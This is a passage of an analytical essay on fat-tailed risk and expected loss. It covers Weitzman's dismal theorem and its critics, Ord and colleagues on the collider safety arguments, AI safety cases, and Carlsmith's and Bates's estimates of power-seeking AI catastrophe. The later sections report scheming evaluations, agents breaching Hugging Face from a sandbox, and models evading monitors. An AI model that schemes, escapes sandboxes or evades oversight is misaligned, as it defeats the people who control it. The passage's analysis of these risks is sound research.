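Now suppose that nobody knows s. There are n past observations of Y, which Weitzman loosely likens to the findings of n studies, and μ is still known, to keep the algebra short. Before seeing the data, one gives each value of s a weight proportional to s^(−k). Bayes's rule multiplies this prior by the probability of the data for each s. Every observation contributes a factor of 1/s and an exponential, so with v as the average squared distance of the observations from μ, the updated weight on s is proportional to

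s^(−(n+k)) exp(−nv/(2s²)).

For large s the exponential is close to 1, which leaves s^(−(n+k)). Large spreads lose probability only as a power of s.

To predict Y, one averages the normal density over these weights:

f(y) ∝ ∫ s^(−(n+k+1)) exp(−[nv + (y − μ)²]/(2s²)) ds

Substituting s = t√(nv + (y − μ)²) moves everything that depends on y outside the integral, and the result is

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2).

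This is Student's t distribution with n + k − 1 degrees of freedom. (Weitzman writes n + k, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.) It looks like a bell curve near the middle, but its density far out falls only as |y|^(−(n+k)). Its tails are therefore fat, meaning that the density there falls more slowly than exponentially.

The price P is the integral of β exp(−ηy) f(y). As y goes to minus infinity, exp(−ηy) grows exponentially while f(y) shrinks only as a power of |y|, so their product increases without limit and the integral is infinite. Averaging the finite formula over s also gives an infinite result, because exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than any power of s.

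The general theorem doesn't require a normal distribution. Even if the underlying shocks have a limited range, an unknown s multiplies that range by an unknown factor, and the probability of large factors declines only as a power of their size.

### Why more data does not help

More observations raise the exponent n + k, but it remains finite. At any particular y, the t distribution approaches the normal as n grows. For every finite n, however, once consumption falls below some level, still lower outcomes contribute more and more to the price. The table shows this level for η = 2, k = 1 and observations with a standard deviation of 0.2.

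| Observations | Consumption, as a share of its median, below which contributions keep rising |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 0.007 |
| 19 | 0.00005 |
| 99 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The expectation is infinite with either four observations or 99. With four, the values of C that make it infinite start at a collapse that one can imagine, but with 99 they start where a year's food for one person weighs less than a bacterium, which is not a possible state of the world. So the theorem matters in practice only where evidence is scarce. Weitzman argues that extreme warming is such a case, because nobody has observed the effects of adding greenhouse gases this fast.

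Whether the price is finite depends on the prior, not on the number of observations. Weitzman chose the prior s^(−k) because it is the only form that doesn't depend on the units of measurement. A larger k gives less weight to large spreads, which has the same effect as adding observations, but no k makes the price finite. That requires a prior that falls much faster than a power. With a prior proportional to exp(−s²/(2τ²)), where τ sets how large a spread one considers plausible, the price is finite if τ is less than 1/η and infinite if it is greater, whatever the number of observations. If η = 2, for example, the price is finite at τ = 0.49 and infinite at τ = 0.51. Weitzman grants that a sufficiently thin-tailed prior makes the price finite, but replies that the price then depends on that prior's parameters.

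### Five per cent above 10°C

To suggest that the theorem matters for climate policy, Weitzman put the chance of warming above 10°C within about two centuries at 5%, and the chance of more than 20°C at 1%. He started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the IPCC had cited in 2007. Their 95th percentiles averaged 7°C, and he judged from their tails that the chance of a sensitivity above 10°C was about 1%. He then allowed for carbon that warming would release from permafrost and soils. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures feedback, and the extra carbon adds about 0.067 to g. This raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C, which he rounded down to 10°C and 20°C.

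Weitzman called the results "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and said they did not rest on hard science. He regarded the crudeness as part of his point, because the theorem is about tails that nobody can measure.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected to Weitzman's averaging of the upper limits from 22 studies. If 10 observations give an upper limit of 0.70 for some mean and another 10,000 give 0.02, averaging the limits gives 0.36, while pooling the observations gives 0.02. Pooling is right when the studies are independent samples of the same thing. If it is unclear which study used a sound method, one should average the studies' probabilities of exceeding 10°C, not their upper limits. One of the 22 studies had also reported an infinite upper limit, and Weitzman got a finite average only by substituting 8.2°C from another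 source.

Weitzman's later article, *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), fits two curves to the upper half of the range for climate sensitivity. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 1.4% under a Pareto curve, whose tail falls as a power, and 7 in 10 million under a normal curve. Evidence about ordinary values is therefore almost no help in determining which tail is right.

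### A value for civilisation

Weitzman made the expected loss finite by setting a level of consumption, D, below which society in effect dies. Marginal utility stops rising at D, and total ruin counts as a finite loss. He did not recommend spending all of the world's income on the climate.

Weitzman chose D using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people accept for small risks of death. Let λ be the extra consumption someone requires per unit of added risk. A person who wants 1% more consumption in return for an added 1-in-10,000 risk of death has a λ of 0.01/0.0001, or 100, which roughly matches estimates for individuals. With η = 2, the utility function becomes 1/D − 1/C, and the definition of λ gives D = 1/(1 + λ).

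For civilisation as a whole, λ would presumably be much larger, but nobody knows how much larger. Suppose society faces a probability q of ruin and could remove it by giving up a share w of consumption. At the largest acceptable share, 1/D − 1/(1 − w) = (1 − q)λ, so w = qλ/(1 + qλ). Weitzman worked out the case in which λ is 1,000 and q is 0.5%. The other rows use the same formula.

| λ | Lowest consumption D | Share worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance of ruin |
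|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of today's | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

These figures hold the probability of ruin fixed, but in the full model a lower D is also less likely to be reached. Lowering D from 1% to 0.1% multiplies marginal utility at the bound by 100 and puts the bound 1.5 times as far out in logarithms. With a power-law tail with 5 degrees of freedom, ruin becomes about 1.5⁵, or 8, times less probable, so its contribution to the price rises about thirteenfold. With 12 degrees of freedom, ruin becomes about 130 times less probable, and its contribution falls slightly. But each further tenfold cut in D multiplies marginal utility by 100 again while moving the bound out by a smaller proportion, so for any finite amount of data the rise in marginal utility eventually outweighs the fall in probability.

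If D is fixed, however, the price converges to its true value with enough data. Weitzman accepts that the practical question is whether there is enough evidence for a given λ.

### Capping the value of a unit

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, denies that marginal utility can be infinite. Zero consumption usually means death, so he accepts that the value of an extra unit of consumption would then be very high, perhaps a large multiple of the value of a statistical life, but still finite.

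His example compares two distributions of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. One is exponential and has a thin tail. The other is a Pareto distribution in which the chance of exceeding T is (1 + T)^(−4/3). Warming of T degrees leaves a share 1/(1 + T) of consumption, so with η = 2 marginal utility is (1 + T)². Its expected value is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the Pareto. Pindyck then supposes that marginal utility stops rising at some temperature. His formulas give these expected values:

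| Temperature at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin-tailed exponential | Fat-tailed Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed exponential distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed Pareto. Both give the same chance of warming above 4.5°C, but median warming is 1.4°C under the exponential and only 0.7°C under the Pareto. When two distributions give the same chance of passing a threshold, the one with the fatter tail does not necessarily have the higher expected loss.

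Pindyck's claim that any fat-tailed distribution would make the uncapped value infinite is too strong for his own model. In that model, the uncapped value under the Pareto distribution is infinite only if η is at least 4/3, the distribution's exponent, and it is 4 when η = 1.

Weitzman anticipated this reply. He agreed that capping utility or cutting off the distribution removes the infinity, but argued that the finite result then depends on where the cap goes. The last column of the table supports him, since moving the cap from 5 to 20°C more than doubles the result. But the dependence can be mild. The exponential column hardly changes after 10°C, and even the Pareto column grows only as the two-thirds power of the cap.

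### How fat the tail must be

Nordhaus rejects the premise about marginal utility too. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With η above 1, society would pay no matter how unlikely the impact was, even at odds of one in 10^1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is very expensive.

He also denies that the tail must be fat enough. In a simplified version of his model, the probability that consumption falls below a small fraction c of its former level is proportional to cᵃ, where a is positive. The density is then proportional to c^(a−1), and expected marginal utility is proportional to the integral of c^(a−1−η) down to zero, which is finite exactly when a > η. Expected utility is finite under the weaker condition a > η − 1.

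Weitzman's conclusion holds for every positive η because he assumes a power law in the logarithm of consumption, which is far more pessimistic than a power law in consumption itself. Under a power law in consumption with exponent a = 3, a fall to 0.1% of normal consumption is 1,000 times less probable than a fall to 1%. If the logarithm of consumption follows a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the larger fall is only about 8 times less probable.

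Nordhaus estimated the exponent a from the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. His estimate was 4.2 for ten-year falls in output of more than about 15%, and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. The second estimate had a standard error of 0.75, which he considered too small because the periods overlap. He concluded that the tail was not fat enough for an infinite expectation, since an exponent of 3 would require η to be at least 4. But his estimates describe cumulative probabilities, for which η need only be at least a. An exponent of 3 therefore requires an η of only 3, and an exponent of 2.4 requires only 2.4, both within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck reports for η. The history of output doesn't rule out an infinite expectation, though the most extreme observations all come from Liberia and are weak evidence about the planet.

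A stronger objection is that the model contains no policy. An infinite expected loss would justify unlimited spending only if the spending reduced the part of the tail that makes the expected loss infinite. Nordhaus points out that if no policy could stop the largest asteroids, their contribution to expected loss would be the same under every policy and would not affect the choice between them.

Society may face several such risks at once. Weitzman lists biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems and nuclear proliferation as possible candidates. Pindyck observes that society can't spend 10% of its income on each of twelve catastrophes. If each expected loss were infinite, comparing them would not rank the risks. Weitzman would rank them by how much the evidence limits each tail. He worries less about asteroids than about the climate because astronomers know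 much about asteroid orbits and past collisions.

### A maximum temperature

The expectation also becomes finite if warming has a maximum and some consumption remains at that temperature. Consumption C then can't fall below a positive level, so C^(−η) has a maximum. Nordhaus credits the rigorous proof to Christopher Costello and colleagues, who published *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* in 2010.

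Nordhaus proposed a maximum warming of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. He compared temperature with carbon dioxide over 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. A simple regression, adjusted for the stronger warming near the poles, gives about 10.8°C per doubling. He treated this as an upper bound because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the regression attributes too much of the warming to the gas.

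Weitzman had already argued that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows what damage extreme warming would do. The damage curve in Nordhaus's own climate model gives a loss of 26% of output at 12°C, so with η = 2 an extra unit of consumption would be worth about 1.8 times as much as it is without warming. Under Pindyck's curve, it would be worth 169 times as much at the same temperature. A maximum temperature therefore makes the expected loss finite, but estimates of its size can still vary widely with the damage curve.

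In his 2011 article, Weitzman put less weight on the infinite expected loss and more on this ignorance about damage. He conceded that a fat-tailed distribution of temperature has little practical effect unless extreme warming does far more harm than the standard curve implies. Under that curve, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, the same as if growth had been 1.9% a year.

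David Anthoff and Richard Tol, in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for infinite expected loss in estimates of the damage done by each tonne of carbon dioxide. They estimated how fast the tail of the distribution falls, since a slow enough fall would make the average infinite. Results from two of the three climate-economy models did not support the theorem, while results from the third did at low discount rates. They could not reject the theorem using previously published estimates. A test on model output can't settle whether the theorem holds, though, because the modellers chose the damage curves that largely determine the tail.

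### Losing consumption and losing wellbeing

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, object that infinite expected utility contradicts the axioms of expected utility theory. If a gamble is infinitely bad, mixing any chance of it, however small, into a good prospect makes the mixture infinitely bad, and so worse than any prospect with a finite value. But one of the axioms requires that a sufficiently small chance not reverse a preference in this way. One must therefore either exclude such gambles or bound utility. Arrow and Priebsch bound it both above and below.

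Marginal utility can be unbounded even when utility is bounded. For example, the function √C is zero at C = 0, but its slope there is infinite. Arrow and Priebsch show that marginal utility must become infinite at zero consumption if relative risk aversion stays positive there. So a planner with bounded utility can have a finite expected loss even when Weitzman's price is infinite. That price applies only to a vanishingly small extra unit, and the total benefit of any real policy can't exceed the difference between the best and worst levels of utility.

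The bound must also apply to society's wellbeing as a whole. Antony Millner shows that some ways of combining people's utilities make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when each person's utility is bounded.

With an unknown spread and a t distribution for log consumption, the expected loss therefore depends on what one counts as the loss:

| Quantity averaged | Expected value |
|---|---|
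| Share of today's consumption lost | Finite, at most 100% |
| Loss of wellbeing under logarithmic utility | Finite, given more than 1 degree of freedom |
| Loss of wellbeing with η above 1 | Infinite |
| Value of a tiny sure unit, for any positive η | Infinite |
| Future consumption | Infinite |

The expected loss of consumption is finite because nobody can lose more than all of their consumption. Logarithmic utility has no lower limit, but it is linear in Y, so its average is finite because the t distribution of Y has a finite mean. With η above 1, the loss of wellbeing grows exponentially as Y falls, while the probability in the power-law tail shrinks too slowly to offset it, so the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite.

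The last row comes from the upper tail of the same distribution. The t distribution is symmetrical, so not knowing the spread also fattens the tail of extremely high consumption, and exp(Y) has an infinite mean. If η is above 1, expected wellbeing is still negative infinity, because the gain from unlimited consumption is finite while the loss as consumption approaches zero is not. An η below 1 reverses this, so the same uncertainty makes expected wellbeing positive infinity.

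## The Large Hadron Collider and risks estimated at nearly zero

Weitzman's infinite expected loss came from doubt about how bad an outcome could be. Doubt about an outcome's probability can also raise expected loss, even when everyone agrees how bad the outcome would be. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines scientists' calculations that a catastrophe is almost impossible. Its test case is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva that some critics feared might destroy the Earth.

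Anyone who calculates the probability of a disaster assumes that the calculation and the physics behind it are right. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. The calculated figure is then P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The probability of the disaster itself also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed, written ¬A:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

This is the averaging rule over models, with a flawed argument as the second candidate.

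Suppose scientists put a risk at one in a billion. Their argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and we think that even then the risk would be only one in a thousand. The formula gives

0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed. Even a calculation that the disaster is impossible only makes P(X|A) zero, which leaves the second term as it was.

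### Why the estimate moves up

Subtracting the calculated figure from both sides of the formula gives

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)].

A possible flaw therefore raises the estimate if the risk given a flaw is higher than the calculated risk, and lowers it if that risk is lower. An estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, and almost any other figure that might replace it is higher.

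This does not require a convex or unbounded loss. If the disaster would destroy exactly $1 billion of property, the expected loss is $1 billion times P(X), which is linear in P(X). In the example, it rises from $1 to about $1,000, even though the loss can never exceed $1 billion.

Ord and colleagues accept that the effect reverses when the estimated risk is close to 100%. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 90%, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 30%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%, and the expected property loss falls from $900 million to $780 million. Small doubts hardly change estimates of moderate risks. With the one in a thousand figures used above, a calculated risk of 10% would become 9.99%.

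### How often arguments are flawed

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues began with the rate at which published papers are retracted. The raw rate in a large medical database was 6.3 in 100,000. A statistical analysis by Cokol and colleagues suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a paper can be wrong without anyone noticing or retracting it. They acknowledge that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

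Ord and colleagues also looked at simple arithmetic in hospitals, where mistakes can kill. Across several studies, staff gave about 1 to 2% of drugs in the wrong dose. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, but probably not by many orders of magnitude, so they consider it reasonable to assume a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in an argument. A safety analysis for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, used about 30 steps to estimate a risk below 2 in a billion per year. Even if the chance of error at each step were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

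However, P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) must refer to the same kind of flaw. Suppose 10% of arguments contain a slip, one slip in a hundred overturns the conclusion, and the risk in those cases is one in a thousand. Flaws that overturn the conclusion then have a probability of 0.1%, and they add one in a million to the risk. Multiplying the 10% by the one in a thousand would give one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. One study cited by Ord and colleagues found errors in about 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, but these were mostly rounding and copying mistakes, so that rate can't be multiplied by the risk from an argument that has failed completely.

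### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually divide their doubts into parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, parameter uncertainty concerns its position, speed and mass, and model uncertainty concerns choices such as whether to include the pull of other planets. Ord and colleagues consider this division too crude, because it leaves out failures of the background theory and mistakes that nobody knows they have made. (In its wider sense, model uncertainty covers these too.)

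They divide an argument into its theory T, its model M and its calculations C. The theory and model need only be adequate for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most asteroids. If calculation errors are independent of the rest, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric. Widening the ranges of the inputs would not have revealed any of these errors.

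### The estimates for the collider

Critics of the colliders feared that collisions might tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, produce "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself, or create a black hole that consumes the planet. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, yet the Moon and stars have survived.

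Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. Even in a universe where such collisions often destroyed planets, surviving observers would find their own planet intact, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They allowed for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-part argument that black holes made at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already be apparent because cosmic rays would have made them too. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it,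 or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each part covers cases in which the previous ones fail.

Ord and colleagues still ask how small the remaining risk would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster, P(X), can be at most 1,000 / 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. The same limit applies to P(X|¬A)P(¬A), the part of P(X) that comes from the safety argument being flawed. If only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, which they call a very bold assumption, the risk given a flaw can be at most about 0.15%.

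They found no reason in the safety report to put it that low. They concluded that the report should not be the final word and that people from outside physics should help with further work. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this hardly tests their argument, since harm would almost certainly not have occurred whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

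### The risk if the argument fails

The main objection is that P(X|¬A) is unknown and may be tiny. Most experiments do not destroy the world, even when nobody has written a safety report about them, so the risk might still be very small if the report's argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that this probability is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. They reply that, with so much at stake, anyone who sets it below 0.15% should give a substantive argument.

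The conclusion depends heavily on this number. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the second term of the formula gives these expected deaths:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw | 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,500 | 65,000 |
| 0.15% | 975 | 9,750 |
| 0.01% | 65 | 650 |
| 1 in a million | 0.65 | 6.5 |

Having very little idea of the risk gives us no more reason to choose the first row than the last. The history of RHIC points towards the lower rows, because correcting a real flaw lowered the limit on the risk. That is only one case, though, and the correction relies on a complicated model of when planets form. Ord and colleagues have shown that the safety report's own figures can't establish that the risk is below one in a billion, but their formula alone doesn't show that the risk is much higher.

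They also consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to such a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the expected losses cancel. That answer doesn't work for the collider, because physicists had described possible mechanisms for a disaster.

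Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the scientists' estimate of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the overall estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the scientists' estimate.

### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have begun to write arguments of this kind, known as safety cases. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from test results and other evidence that using a system in a particular way carries an acceptably low risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes them as part of the company's new process for deciding whether to go ahead with its most capable models. An earlier OpenAI post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to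 make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Some of these arguments lead to the conclusion that the risk is close to zero. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading models, including Google DeepMind's, could get around oversight and reason about their own circumstances. They argue that a model that fails these tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

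Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this safety case, which DeepMind had applied to its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they dispute the premise that severe harm would require stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. Two software failures caused large losses without any deception. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and in 2012 a software error lost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the first loss exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but it is enough to cast doubt on the premise. That doubt raises P(¬A) without showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely to cause such harm.

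Testing alone can't easily show that a probability is very small. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 2,995 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. By the same formula, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, which is doubtful for a model that can detect when it is being tested.

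Confidence also falls quickly when an argument has many parts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) analysed a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on seven components, including claims about how fast the developer would detect the attack and shut down the model. If the components are independent and equally credible, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With example values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, and further doubts about the reasoning that connects them, confidence in the whole was 20%.

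These numbers measure confidence in the argument, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. A more thorough case can also score lower because it has more components. In estimates of AI catastrophe that multiply several steps, by contrast, each extra step lowers the estimated danger. Barrett, Fox and colleagues treat overall belief that a system is safe as depending on the probability of safety stated in the claim and on confidence in the argument, but they give no formula for combining the two. The formula of Ord and colleagues does combine them, but it also requires an estimate of the risk if the argument fails. Suppose a developer claims a one in a million risk of severe harm with 95% confidence. If the risk is 1% when the argument fails, the overall risk is about one in 2,000. For the overall risk to be below one in 10,000, the risk if the argument fails would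 have to be less than about 0.2%.

A developer can reduce that third number by adding safeguards that still work when the main argument fails. OpenAI uses several layers of protection for this reason. In July 2026 its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) alone. How much a second layer helps depends on whether the layers fail together. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. When nobody knows how the failures are related, *R-BED* gives an upper bound of 1%. Independence is a risky assumption because a model that can escape a sandbox may also be better at evading a monitor.

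Outside checks can lower the chance of an unnoticed flaw. Ord and colleagues recommended independent replication and a "red team" that tries to show that a risk is real. OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this as partly a response to political pressure. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think checks before release come too late to be enough on their own. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design as well as its test results. Without that history, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

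The same scrutiny can lower an estimate of danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method for assessing arguments to a fictional company's safety case and to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who accepts the book's reasoning will put the risk from superhuman AI close to certainty, so allowing for a possible flaw in that reasoning can mainly lower the estimate.

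## A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe with uncertain steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split one argument for AI catastrophe into steps and gave each step a probability, which makes the argument easier to examine. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans to reach their goals and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He estimated the probability that they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

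| Step | Probability, given the steps above it |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
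| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. He warned readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. Using low and high values for the steps gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

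If an existential catastrophe counts as a fixed loss, uncertainty about the six steps affects expected loss only by changing the probability of catastrophe.

### A survey of 42 people

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Alex Bates, 2022) argues that such doubt makes the world look much safer. Bates, whose background is in health economics, posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow. It was an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk at 15% if AI of this kind is invented. Open Philanthropy, another grantmaker, later ran a similar contest and gave the essay a third prize of $25,000. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

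Bates surveyed 42 readers of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that Bates took the invention of AI as given and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

| Step, given the steps above it | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use the systems | 97.2% | 95.1% |
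| Aligned systems much harder to build at first than misaligned but attractive ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AI meets situations that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

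Most of the gap between the two groups comes from the fifth step, whether people could contain an AI that had begun to misbehave.

Each percentage in the table combines several answers using the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 80% means odds of 4 and 20% means odds of ¼. The geometric mean is found by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into odds, which then give a probability.

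To examine what the 18.7% left out, Bates ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplied the six answers together, so one simulated risk might combine the first person's view of incentives with the thirtieth person's view of containment. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%, but their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which Bates used as the headline figure.

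The method came from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain 10 billion other civilisations or none. The average number would be 5 billion, but an empty sky would be no surprise, because it had a 50% chance. The question was how likely the number was to be zero, which can't be worked out from the average alone. With AI, the uncertain quantity is already a probability, so its average is the overall chance of catastrophe. If the coin decided between a 3% and a 33% chance of catastrophe, the chance before the toss would be 18%.

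### Three figures from the same answers

The three results differ because of the kind of average and the point at which Bates took it.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Pool each step by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply the sampled answers, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply the sampled answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

For the ordinary mean, the order makes no difference. Let X and Y be the sampled probabilities of two steps. Then

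E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. Because the computer drew each step separately, the covariance was zero, and the mean of the product equalled the product of the means. The same holds for six steps. When Bates took the ordinary mean of each column of answers and multiplied the six means, the result was 9.74%. The small difference from 9.65% came from random sampling and missing answers.

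So independent uncertainty about the steps does not change the probability of catastrophe, as long as each step keeps the same mean. The product is linear in each step's probability when the others are fixed, so spreading that probability around the same mean does not change the product's expected value.

Bates gave an intuitive reason to expect a lower figure. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a final step at 100% can't raise that. This is true within any one run, but the runs with no low draw offset it in the average. Suppose each of six steps is independently and equally likely to be 20% or 100%, instead of fixed at 60%. The median risk falls from 4.7% to 0.8%, but the mean stays at 4.7%. A third of that mean comes from the one combination in 64 in which every step is at 100%.

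The geometric mean of odds falls for a different reason. When a risk is small, its odds are nearly equal to its probability, so the geometric mean depends on the average logarithm of the risks. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality, spreading the risks out while keeping their mean fixed lowers that average, and a few tiny products can outweigh many moderate ones.

The remaining fall, from 18.7% to 9.65%, arises because the 18.7% was calculated from geometric means of odds, although it looks like an effect of uncertainty on the ordinary mean. Bates illustrated the difference with answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%. Their ordinary mean is 83%, but their geometric mean of odds is 99%, because the last two answers express very different degrees of confidence. The curve that converts log-odds into probability is convex below 50% and concave above it, so a symmetrical spread in log-odds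 pulls the ordinary mean towards 50%. All six pooled values in the survey were above 50%, so the corresponding ordinary means were generally lower, and the small reductions multiplied across the steps.

If the geometric values are treated as the original estimates, uncertainty therefore appears to nearly halve the risk. It would hardly change Carlsmith's own risk estimate, because two of his step probabilities are below 50%. If the odds of each step were equally likely to be three times higher or three times lower, the mean risk would fall from 5.1% to 4.7%.

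### Which average to bet on

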